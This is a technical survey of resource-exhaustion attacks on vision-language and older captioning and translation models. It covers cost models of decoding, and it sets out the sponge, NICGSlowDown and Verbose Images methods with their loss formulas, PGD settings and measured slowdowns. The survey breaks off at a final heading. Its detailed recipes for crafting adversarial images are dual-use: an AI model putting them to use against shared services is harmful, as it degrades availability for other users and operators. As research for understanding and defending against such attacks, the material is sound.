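# Resource-exhaustion attacks on multimodal models: adversarial images that inflate response length, latency and energy use

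## How a vision-language model answers, and why long answers cost more

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing time and electricity. A resource-exhaustion attack is an input designed to make a model use more time, energy or memory. Against VLMs, the input is usually a photograph with slightly altered pixels. The changes make the model write hundreds of words about an image it would otherwise have described in one sentence. Papers also call these energy-latency attacks, latency attacks or sponge attacks. The first such images for large VLMs date from 2024, but earlier attacks on smaller captioning and translation models go back to 2020.

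### From picture to answer

When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a description, the picture goes first to an image encoder, a neural network that cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the patch shows. A second, smaller network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's word inputs. The number of visual tokens depends on the model and sometimes on the size of the picture. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) profiled five small vision-language models, some with a fixed number of visual tokens and some whose number varies with picture size. InternVL3 and Gemma-3 resize every picture to one internal format and produce about 260 visual tokens from it. Qwen2.5-VL produces 73 from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,033 from one of 896 by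 896.

The visual tokens, the user's words and any standing instructions from the operator then form one sequence, which the language model reads all at once in a stage called prefill. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer, as *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) explains, so its length largely determines the time to first token, which is how long a user waits before the answer begins. Operators watch this delay closely, and the serving system *Stream2LLM* (2026) is designed to shorten it by starting prefill while parts of the input are still arriving. An image that only lengthens the answer doesn't change the time to first token of its own request, because the extra computation happens after that token.

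During decoding, the model writes the rest of the answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs again. One of these tokens is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the answer ends when the model picks it. Otherwise, decoding continues until the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens allowed by the operator or the model's own limit. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives these as the two ways an answer ends.

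Nobody knows in advance when the model will produce the EOS token, and *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its definition of the scheduling problem. The probability of EOS at each step depends on everything the model has processed so far, including the image, so whoever supplies the image has some influence over when the answer stops.

### The price of one more token

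A model takes longer to generate a token than to read one because of how the graphics processor (GPU) uses its memory. To process anything, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. During prefill, it fetches them once and applies them to all the input tokens together. During decoding, it fetches them again for every output token and spends most of its time waiting for memory instead of calculating.

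Zhan and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their measurements:

time ≈ p · S + d · T + c

Here S and T are the numbers of input and output tokens, p is the time each additional input token adds, d is the time each additional output token adds, and c is a fixed overhead. On a laptop GPU, p ranged from 0.14 to 0.74 milliseconds, and d ranged from 3.14 milliseconds for a one-billion-parameter model to 12.46 milliseconds for Gemma-3-4B, which has four billion parameters. Depending on the model, an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token.

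For Gemma-3-4B with 300 input tokens, prefill and overhead take about 0.27 seconds. Generating a 100-token answer adds 1.25 seconds, for a total of 1.5 seconds, while a 1,000-token answer brings the total to 12.7 seconds. Ten times as much text takes a little over eight times as long because the fixed part does not grow. If an adversarial image caused the longer answer, that ratio would be the attack's amplification, the usual term for the resources used by the attacked request divided by those used by the same request with the clean image.

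Energy is average power multiplied by duration. Zhan and colleagues found that, for a given model and machine, average power varied by less than 5 per cent across picture sizes, picture contents and prompts, so energy use depended mostly on how long the model ran. They tested the same 40 photographs with two different prompts on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer board for robots. Asked to describe the image, InternVL3-1B wrote 398 tokens on average and used 291 joules. Asked for the main object in one word, it wrote 3 tokens and used 28 joules. Prefill took 1.8 seconds both times, while decoding took 18 seconds in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

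Constant power is a simplification, and it may hold only for this kind of hardware. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short phase at high power and decoding as a long phase at lower power. If so, energy grows somewhat more slowly than time as the answer gets longer. The relationship between energy and output length is still close to linear. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found energy almost perfectly proportional to output length (R² = 0.999), and Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) had already reported a roughly linear link for VLMs in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*.

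Energy use varies even among ordinary photographs at the same resolution. In the Jetson test, InternVL3-1B used between 104 and 428 joules per photograph, because crowded scenes drew longer descriptions. An attack image also increases energy use by lengthening the answer, but to a greater degree. In these models, the number of visual tokens depends on the picture's dimensions, so changing pixel values without changing the size does not make prefill longer, which leaves the length of the answer as the target.

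To see how far the laptop figures carry over to a data centre, we can compare them with timings from *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026). The study used text prompts only and timed Mistral-Small-2603, a model with 119 billion parameters, through its maker's commercial service. It estimates 6.7 milliseconds per output token and 0.018 per input token, a ratio of about 370. Its formula also includes a term that grows with the square of the input length and another that makes each output token slower after a long input. *The Real Cost of Context* argues that energy estimates neglect the input, and it is right about very long inputs. At 200,000 input tokens, its coefficients give about 14 seconds for prefill and 18 seconds for writing 2,000 tokens. A single picture adds far fewer input tokens than that. At 1,000 input tokens, which is well below the range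 measured, the same coefficients give about 18 milliseconds for prefill, less than the time needed to write three output tokens.

High-resolution pictures on weak hardware are an exception. With 896 by 896 pixel pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the Jetson spent 18.7 seconds on prefill and 15.8 seconds writing an answer of about 109 tokens. A longer answer would still add its full writing time, but the total time would grow by a smaller multiple because the clean request was already slow.

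Zhan and colleagues ran one request at a time, which leaves open whether decoding dominates as strongly when a server handles many together. Kwon and colleagues point out that a server decoding a batch of requests fetches the weights once for all of them, so generating one more token in one answer probably uses fewer resources than it would on an otherwise idle machine. Each request still needs its own working memory, however.

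### What the model has to remember

That working memory is the KV cache. For every token it has read or written, the model keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, at each of its layers, and it consults them when it chooses the next token. Without the cache it would have to compute them all afresh at every step. The price is memory that grows with each token of the answer. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size in bytes as

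2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within a layer, each storing vectors of the given dimension. A model built like Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, which makes 320 KiB per token. A sequence of 32,000 tokens then occupies about 10 GiB, and one of 128,000 about 40 GiB. Older designs were more wasteful: Kwon and colleagues calculated 800 KB per token for OPT, a model with only 13 billion parameters, or up to 1.6 GB for one request at its limit of 2,048 tokens.

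A longer answer therefore occupies more memory and holds it for longer. According to *Stream2LLM*, when the cache fills up, the operator can serve fewer requests at once or interrupt some to free their space. A long answer can thus delay other users' requests, especially under continuous batching, where a new request joins the batch as soon as another finishes.

The model also has to read the cache entries for all earlier tokens at every decoding step. Li and colleagues count T·S + T(T−1)/2 reads for an answer of T tokens after an input of S tokens. After 300 input tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 0.8 million reads and one of 10,000 tokens about 53 million, 66 times as many for ten times the text. This suggests that the straight-line formula must eventually curve upwards, but at moderate lengths the curve is too slight to matter. Krupp and colleagues tested a term in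 the square of the output length, with answers of up to 2,000 tokens, and dropped it as statistically insignificant, presumably because its effect is small compared with that of fetching the weights. Published attacks that stop at a cap of a few hundred or a thousand tokens are well within the range where the straight line holds.

### Altering the picture

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a model responds in a way its owner did not intend. Images suit this better than text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of machine learning attacks that image data are continuous, so an attacker can apply gradient methods directly. A word cannot be adjusted by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

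The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. A digital colour picture stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and a common budget in this field lets each value change by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ (infinity-norm) budget of 8/255. It is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person should not notice the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this kind of budget their standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but also called for fuller measures of what looks alike to a human.

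Within the budget, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker writes down a loss L, a number that is low when the model behaves as the attacker wishes, and repeats one step:

x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

x′ is the altered picture. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by a small fixed amount α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then brings any value that differs too much from the original back within the budget. Mądry and colleagues add where this formula subtracts, because they wanted to raise a classifier's error. Gao and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step α of 1 and 1,000 repetitions per picture.

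Answer length cannot serve as the loss because it is a whole number produced by a chain of random picks and has no gradient. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* that measured time and energy are also unsuitable, because they are noisy and depend on the serving software. Attackers instead minimise a stand-in, such as the probability of the EOS token, and much of the difference between published attacks is in which stand-in they use.

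PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and kept reaching similar losses, which is reassuring, but they used small image classifiers. The published response lengths for VLMs are best read as what attacks have achieved so far, not as the maximum possible. For this reason, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) decline to call such results worst cases in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

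### What the attacker can see

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and the architecture has white-box access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see the outputs, but knows little or nothing about the model's internals. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Black-box services also differ in how much they return. Some include the probabilities of the tokens they chose, while others return only the text, but a user who sees the text can still count its length.

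Ni and colleagues need gradients only while they build the attack image, on a copy of the target or on a substitute model of their own. They then submit the image through the normal interface, like any other user. If the substitute differs from the target, success depends on transfer, the effect that an image built on one model has on another. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access, which is true of sending an image. To build one, Gao and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the model in their main experiments, and later work had to examine how much an attacker can do without it.

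### Slow answers, wrong answers and floods of requests

Most research on adversarial images concerns wrong answers, such as a classifier mistaking a stop sign for something else or a chatbot breaking its safety rules because of a picture. NIST classifies attacks that make a system perform incorrectly as integrity attacks. Resource-exhaustion attacks are availability attacks, which NIST defines by whether other users can get timely and reliable access to the service. The answer may stay correct during such an attack, and Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor can miss the attack altogether if it checks the quality of results without also tracking timing or repetition. The distinction between integrity and availability is less clear for VLMs than for, say, object detectors, because a VLM that keeps writing past the natural end of its answer often repeats itself or strays from the task.

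Ordinary denial-of-service attacks also target availability, but they do so by flooding a server with requests or oversized data until the network or the connection tables are overloaded. Operators respond with rate limits and filters. A resource-exhaustion image instead increases the computation each request requires. It passes those filters because it is a valid file of normal size and arrives at a normal rate. Gu and colleagues compare it to an older attack on web software that uses a short text pattern chosen so that matching it takes a program an enormous number of steps.

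The number of requests still matters, because one long answer will not bring down a service. Ni and colleagues assume an attacker who repeatedly submits requests that trigger long answers to machines that other people share. If each request puts ten times the usual load on the server, the attacker needs only a tenth as many to produce the same total load.

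## Sponge examples and slowed captioning models, 2020 to 2022

Attacks that make neural networks use more resources are older than large VLMs. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues asked whether two inputs of the same size could make a network use very different amounts of energy, and whether an attacker could find the inputs that use the most. They called these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy, and presented their work as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system. Gu and colleagues also list ILFO, a 2020 attack on networks that do less work on easy inputs, which eliminated up to 100 per cent of that saving.

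### Two ways to make an input expensive

Shumailov and colleagues started from two hypotheses about how an input could make a model use more energy or time. The first concerns activation sparsity, the share of a network's intermediate values (its activations) that are zero. Many networks pass these values through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because multiplying by zero always gives zero, some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros when moving data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces these savings.

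The second hypothesis concerns the amount of data a network handles internally, which varies most in language models. A translation model splits its input into tokens, and common words need far fewer tokens than unusual strings of the same length. "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters, takes 4 tokens. With one typo it takes 7, and a 16-character string of alternating letters and slashes takes 16. The output can also get longer.

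To find expensive inputs, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random texts or images, measures what each one costs, keeps the most expensive tenth, then combines and randomly alters these to make the next pool. The measure can be an estimate of the number of operations, which requires the model's weights, or simply the time or energy of a response, which doesn't. For images they also tried a gradient method with the loss

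L = −Σ ‖a‖₂

where a stands for the activations of one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A lower loss means larger activations overall, a smooth stand-in for the number of non-zero ones, which has no useful gradient.

### Large effects on translation

The largest effects came from text. With inputs of only 15 characters, sponge texts raised the GPU energy of two English-to-German translation models by factors of 28 and 31, and that of an English-to-Russian model by 26. Time rose by factors of 23 to 26. The energy of an English-to-French model rose by a factor of only 4.3, possibly because its outputs were shorter. On a simulated chip, energy use hardly varied among the German sponge texts or among the Russian ones, as expected if they all reached the model's output limit. The French sponge texts varied more and used about a sixth as much energy.

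Sponge examples can greatly increase a language model's energy use without making it write more. RoBERTa classifies text and does not generate any, so its results give an idea of the effect of longer inputs alone. Sponge texts of 50 characters doubled its energy use on a test of grammatical acceptability and multiplied it by 27 on a pronoun-resolution test.

These figures apply to attackers who have access to the model's internals. Shumailov and colleagues also tested sponge texts built for one translation model on three others. Time and energy rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.3 on those models, compared with 26 to 43 on the original.

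They also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, guided only by its response times. Texts of 50 characters produced translations thousands of characters long. The slowest took 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, which gives the paper's headline factor of 6,000. The 6 seconds is probably more informative than the factor, because the 1-millisecond baseline suggests cached answers or some other shortcut. On the researchers' own GPU, ordinary translations of short texts took 53 to 253 milliseconds. They also suspected caching, because texts that had been slow came back quickly when sent again.

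### Small effects on image classifiers

Sponge attacks have far fewer ways to raise energy use in image classifiers, which usually rescale every picture to the same dimensions and return a single label. They can exploit only sparsity, the share of zeros in the network's calculations. Shumailov and colleagues tested seven classifiers and found that sponge images used 1 to 3 per cent more energy than ordinary photographs. Even this small increase was measured on a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros.

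The simulator results also show that an attacker had little to gain. On ordinary photographs, the zero-skipping chip used 87 per cent as much energy as a chip without zero-skipping when running ResNet-18, a common classifier, and 71 per cent as much when running DenseNet-161. An image that left no zeros would therefore raise energy use by about 15 per cent on ResNet-18 and 41 per cent on DenseNet-161, but the attack raised it by only 3 and 2 per cent respectively.

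Hardware that does not exploit sparsity does about as much work for a zero as for any other number. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU code for dense networks generally does not skip zeros. Shumailov and colleagues measured a 1.5 per cent increase on a CPU for MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, and needed 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to detect it reliably. On a GPU, temperature control made the readings vary by more than 15 per cent, which would hide an effect of this size.

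Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, later worked out what the sponge images had in common: large areas of flat, uniform colour. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors over the picture, and a flat area matches none of them, so their outputs cluster tightly around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts these outputs before they reach ReLU. With positive scaling, an output x survives as a non-zero value if

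x > μ − β · s / γ

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation that the network recorded for this channel during training, and γ and β are the scale and shift it learned. In common networks such as ResNet, the threshold on the right is more often negative than positive. When it is negative, outputs clustered tightly around zero all pass, while a detailed photograph produces widely spread outputs, the lowest of which are cut off.

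This explanation led to a much faster attack. Müller and Quiring generated almost uniform pictures with a trace of random noise, which took practically no time, while the older methods needed between 23 and 136 minutes per image on the same machine. On ResNet-18, 71 per cent of the values after ReLU were non-zero for the uniform pictures, 67 per cent for both kinds of sponge image and 59 per cent for ordinary photographs. The genetic algorithm still did slightly better on the three DenseNets. Picking the 100 best photographs from a standard collection of 50,000 worked nearly as well on most models.

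Müller and Quiring also identified two obstacles to a stronger attack. The picture's influence on activations fades in deeper layers, and no picture can match all the first layer's pattern detectors at once. Müller and Quiring closely reproduced the original activation densities but did not measure energy. A later study, cited by Gu and colleagues, measured energy use and found an increase of at most about 3 per cent on its image classifiers. It could not reproduce the original results.

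### Captions that do not end

The translation results suggested that output length was the more promising target. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022) as the next step. Both attacks make tiny changes to a text so that a translation model delays its EOS token. Gu and colleagues report that NMTSloth raised CPU time by 85 to 3,153 per cent by changing one character or token. Engorgio, a later attack on text-only large language models, optimises prompts that suppress the EOS token.

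Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to images in *NICGSlowDown*. They attacked captioning models in which a convolutional encoder summarises the picture and a recurrent decoder writes the caption one word at a time, using the previous word and an internal state that it updates at each step. Their images were real photographs with small changes, unlike the sponge images, which the genetic algorithm had evolved from random pixels.

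Their loss has two parts. At each position i in the caption, let s be the raw score from which the model computes each token's probability, m the average score weighted by these probabilities, and o the token the model chose:

L_EOS = average over i of ( s(EOS) − m )

L_dep = average over i of ( s(o) − m )

L = L_EOS + λ · L_dep

Minimising L_EOS makes the model less likely to end the caption at each position. Minimising L_dep, which is weighted by λ, makes the words the model has already chosen less likely.

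Suppressing the EOS token may not be enough. In an example from the paper, a six-token caption has an EOS probability of practically zero at the first four positions, 0.09 at the fifth and 0.91 at the sixth. The attack has to change the last position, but if the preceding words stay the same, the sentence is complete there and the decoder is likely to stop. Lowering the probability of the chosen words leads the decoder to a different sentence, which may not end at the same point.

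Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 optimisation steps per picture, with a penalty for changes beyond a set limit. They tried one limit on the overall size of the change (the L2 norm) and another on the largest change to any pixel value. The pixel limit was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels of 255. Changes could exceed it because the penalty only discouraged larger ones, and they averaged 0.04, or about 10 levels.

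The tests covered four models, two trained on the Flickr8k photo collection and two on the larger MS-COCO, with captions capped at 60 tokens. The table gives the average increase over the clean photographs.

| Encoder and decoder | Decoder steps, overall limit | GPU time, overall limit | Decoder steps, pixel limit | GPU time, pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt + LSTM | +484% | +290% | +354% | +242% |
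| GoogLeNet + RNN | +481% | +223% | +271% | +72% |
| MobileNet + LSTM | +434% | +297% | +380% | +211% |
| ResNet + RNN | +409% | +193% | +115% | +55% |

The largest figure in the abstract of *NICGSlowDown*, 483.86 per cent, is the increase in decoder steps, although the abstract and Gu and colleagues both describe it as an increase in latency. GPU time for the same model rose by 290 per cent and CPU time by 199 per cent, partly because the encoder runs only once however long the caption is. Chen and colleagues did not measure energy.

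The 60-token cap probably determined the largest results. The increase for the ResNeXt model stayed at exactly 483.86 per cent when a weight in the objective varied by a factor of 100, which suggests that nearly all its captions had reached the cap. If so, the clean captions averaged about 10 tokens.

Ordinary noise changed the number of steps by less than 8 per cent. Two standard attacks designed to produce wrong captions lengthened them by at most 87 per cent, so the new objective clearly mattered. It also cut the captions' BLEU score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, by 69 to 100 per cent. A user would notice something was wrong, even if the altered photograph looked normal.

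The attack needed the model's weights, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their images transferred to other models.

### Costlier steps and more steps

Sponge images increase the work in each step of a computation, while NICGSlowDown increases the number of steps, which can add far more work. A classifier performs a fixed number of multiplications per picture, so a sponge image can at most undo what the hardware saves by skipping zeros. For a model that writes text, the number of steps can grow by a factor of up to the output cap divided by the normal length of an answer. That factor was about 6 for the captioning models, but it can be far higher elsewhere. Gu and colleagues report that NMTSloth examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 capped output at between 500 and 600 tokens.

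Extra steps also take time and energy on any hardware, whether or not it skips zeros. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what kind of chip the service uses, although the chip affects how much time and energy each step takes.

Large VLMs could run for many more decoding steps, but NICGSlowDown's objective did not suit them well. Chen and colleagues assumed a decoder that always picks the most probable token. Such a decoder gives the same picture the same caption every time, so the words in L_dep are the words it will write. Many VLMs instead sample each token from the predicted probabilities. The same picture can then produce a different answer on every run, and one optimisation step may lower the probability of words that do not appear in the next. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for designing a new objective. The EOS part is less affected, since the token to suppress is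 the same in every answer. The older methods still lengthened captions. On BLIP-2, a VLM whose captions of clean MS-COCO photographs averaged 9 tokens, Gao and colleagues obtained 23 with a sponge-style loss and 104 with NICGSlowDown.

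## Verbose Images, 2024: the first attack built for large vision-language models

Gao and colleagues published the first attack designed for large VLMs in January 2024 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They call their altered photographs verbose images. Like NICGSlowDown, the method lowers the probability of the EOS token and steers the model away from its usual answer, but it doesn't need to know which words that answer contains. A few months later, Gao, Gu and colleagues explained the reasoning more fully and added a version for video in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024).

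*Verbose Images* used images to attack BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. These four models date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest contain a language model with seven billion parameters. The results are now mainly of historical interest. Verbose images still lengthen the answers of newer models, but *Hidden Tail* (2025) and *ChronoPatch* (2026) both report stronger attacks.

### Making the usual answer less likely

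As the example from NICGSlowDown illustrated, lowering the EOS probability achieves little if the model still writes its usual sentence. The probability of that whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(y₁, …, y_N) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Given an ordinary photograph, the model assigns a high probability to almost every token of the usual caption. Gao and colleagues therefore try to lower each token's probability, which makes the whole caption much less likely.

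### Three losses

Let f_i be the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary at position i of an answer of N tokens. The EOS loss is the average probability of the EOS token over all positions:

L_EOS = (1/N) · Σ f_i(EOS)

It covers every position because the answer could stop at any of them.

The uncertainty loss makes each next token harder to predict:

L_unc = Σ D(f_i ‖ U)

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens, D(f_i ‖ U) equals ln V − H(f_i), where H is the entropy, so minimising the divergence maximises the entropy. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a position adds 10.4 to the loss if the model is certain of the next token, 9.7 if it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 5.8 if it spreads it evenly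 over 100.

The uncertainty loss does not target any particular word, so it applies to whatever answer the model produces at each optimisation step. It also lowers the EOS probability indirectly, because nearly all the probability is on the EOS token at the end of a caption, and flattening the distribution moves some of it to other tokens.

The diversity loss concerns the model's hidden states, the vectors of internal values it computes for each token:

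L_div = −‖[g₁; g₂; …; g_N]‖_*

Here g_i is the hidden state of token i, and the brackets stack these vectors into a matrix. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions the vectors span, but like answer length it is a whole number without a useful gradient. Gao and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two identical hidden states of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2. The minus sign means that the attack raises the norm. Gao and colleagues intend the constantly changing internal states to keep the model from settling on a coherent, finished answer. The norm is an imperfect substitute for rank because it also grows when the vectors get longer without becoming more varied.

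### Balancing the losses over 1,000 steps

The three losses differ greatly in size. The EOS loss can never exceed 1, whereas every position can add up to about 10 to the uncertainty loss. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculate the weight of each loss L_k at every step t:

λ_k(t) = |L_unc| / |L_k| / T_k(t), with T_k(t) = a_k · ln t + b_k

The ratio |L_unc| / |L_k| scales each loss to the size of the uncertainty loss, and T_k then reduces its weight as the optimisation proceeds. T is 10 ln t − 20 for the EOS loss and 0.5 ln t + 1 for the diversity loss, so the weighted EOS loss shrinks much faster. It is about 0.7 times the weighted diversity loss at step 10, an eighth of it at step 100 and an eleventh at step 1,000.

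The EOS loss can still work when its weighted value is small. The formula for its weight divides by the loss's current value, so cutting the average EOS probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01. To avoid sudden jumps, each new weight is 90% the previous weight and 10% the newly calculated one.

Gao and colleagues can't have run the formula exactly as printed. Both constants for the uncertainty loss are zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. T for the EOS loss is also negative during the first seven steps, which would raise the EOS probability instead of lowering it, though this hardly matters over 1,000 steps.

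The rest is ordinary projected gradient descent, starting from the photograph plus random noise within the budget.

### Results on four models

Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 8, capped output at 512 tokens, and averaged three runs on a single A100 data-centre GPU. The models chose tokens by nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the smallest group of tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. BLIP and BLIP-2 received no text prompt, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were asked "What is the content of this image?"

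For comparison, the researchers also tried random noise, a sponge-style loss that maximises activations, and the NICGSlowDown loss. Each cell in the table shows the average tokens, seconds and joules for MS-COCO.

| Image | BLIP | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 10 / 0.21 / 9.5 | 9 / 0.39 / 16 | 64 / 2.97 / 152 | 45 / 10.4 / 330 |
| Random noise | 10 / 0.17 / 8.6 | 10 / 0.43 / 18 | 63 / 2.91 / 149 | 45 / 10.4 / 327 |
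| Sponge-style loss | 66 / 1.10 / 74 | 23 / 0.73 / 30 | 93 / 4.10 / 210 | 220 / 43.8 / 1,391 |
| NICGSlowDown | 179 / 2.84 / 221 | 104 / 3.78 / 157 | 94 / 4.08 / 201 | 233 / 46.4 / 1,479 |
| Verbose image | 319 / 5.13 / 407 | 227 / 7.97 / 322 | 140 / 6.15 / 316 | 321 / 67.1 / 2,113 |

Verbose images produced the longest answers on every model, and the ImageNet results were similar. The increases given in the abstract, 7.87 times for MS-COCO and 8.56 times for ImageNet, compare lengths averaged over all four models. For individual models on MS-COCO, the increase ranged from 2.2 times for InstructBLIP to 32 times for BLIP. Much of this variation arises because BLIP's answers to unaltered images are normally ten tokens long, while InstructBLIP's are 64.

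On MiniGPT-4, the sponge-style loss produced 63 per cent of the increase that verbose images did, even though it does not target the EOS token. Random noise of the same size had no effect. MiniGPT-4 apparently produces longer responses whenever an optimised perturbation disrupts its processing strongly enough, so the new losses do not account for all of the increase on this model.

The averages also don't show that verbose images tended to produce either long or short answers, with fewer in between. Gao and colleagues read the short answers and found that in some cases, mostly on BLIP and BLIP-2, the attack had failed. In others, mostly on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the image confused the model so much that it generated an apology and a statement that it could not describe the picture.

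The attack also lengthened BLIP-2's answers to questions, from 6 to 272 tokens on a visual question-answering test and from 6 to 280 on a visual reasoning test.

### What the extra tokens cost

MiniGPT-4's response time rose almost in proportion to response length. It averaged 45 tokens in 10.4 seconds (0.23 seconds per token) on clean MS-COCO photographs and 321 tokens in 67.1 seconds (0.21 seconds per token) on verbose images. Almost all of the added time came from the extra tokens, since the time per token did not increase. The slightly lower time per token for long answers is consistent with a fixed overhead. A straight line through the two averages gives about 1.1 seconds of overhead and 0.206 seconds for each token.

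Energy followed the same pattern, at 7.3 joules per token for clean photographs and 6.6 for verbose images. The answer to a verbose image used 1,784 joules more than the answer to a clean one, or about half a watt-hour. Average power stayed nearly constant on three of the models, at about 32 watts for MiniGPT-4, 41 for BLIP-2 and 51 for InstructBLIP. On BLIP it rose from 45 to 79 watts, so energy grew 43-fold while length grew 32-fold. BLIP's clean captions took only 0.2 seconds, which may be too short for an accurate power reading.

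The time per token depends heavily on the software. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use Vicuna-7B as their language model and ran on the same type of GPU, yet each additional token took 0.04 seconds on InstructBLIP and 0.21 seconds on MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's 67-second answers were therefore probably due in large part to slow research code.

MiniGPT-4's response times varied less than a linear relationship between length and time would predict. The lengths of its answers to verbose images had a standard deviation of 223 tokens, which at 0.21 seconds per token should correspond to about 46 seconds, but Gao and colleagues report 11.5 seconds. They may have averaged the times over groups of images before calculating the standard deviation. Zhan and colleagues provide better evidence for individual answers. They found a correlation of 0.98 between output tokens and total time across 116 answers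 from InternVL3-1B.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Gao and colleagues attacked BLIP-2 with every combination of the losses to separate their effects. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Losses used | MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 119 | 148 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 |
| EOS and uncertainty | 178 | 218 |
| EOS and diversity | 151 | 152 |
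| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 | 206 |
| All three | 227 | 251 |

The uncertainty loss contributed most to answer length. Removing it from the full attack shortened the MS-COCO answers by 76 tokens, compared with about 50 for either of the other two losses. Even without the EOS loss, which directly suppresses the EOS token, the attack produced answers 20 times as long as those for clean images.

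The weighting of the losses mattered about as much as any single loss. With all three losses but no fading or smoothing of the weights, responses on MS-COCO averaged 152 tokens. Fading alone raised the average to 200, and smoothing alone raised it to 187.

Larger perturbation budgets produced longer answers, but with diminishing returns. On MS-COCO, a budget of 2 brightness levels produced 92 tokens, ten times the length for clean images. A budget of 4 gave 141 tokens, 8 gave 227, 16 gave 251 and 32 gave 287. Going from 8 to 32 lengthened answers by only 27 per cent, while LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, rose from 0.036 to 0.161. This supports choosing 8 as a compromise between length and visibility.

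The way the model picks its tokens had a larger effect. Given verbose images, BLIP-2 generated 227 tokens with nucleus sampling and 324 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable, gave 437, close to the cap.

These tests only partly support the claim that random sampling holds NICGSlowDown back. Its images produced 195 tokens under greedy decoding and 104 under nucleus sampling, but 208 under top-k sampling, where the model picks at random from the ten most probable tokens. Randomness alone therefore can't explain the drop under nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling can admit far more than ten tokens when the distribution is flat, and that may matter more. Verbose images still produced longer responses in every setting, 1.4 to 2.2 times as long on MS-COCO.

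When Gao and colleagues changed BLIP-2's output cap, the average response length changed almost in proportion. It was 62 tokens with a cap of 128, 109 with 256, 227 with 512 and 418 with 1,024, or between 41 and 48 per cent of the cap. Many responses must have run until they reached the cap, so the averages in the main table, which used a cap of 512, depend on that cap as well as on the strength of the attack.

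### The cost of making an image

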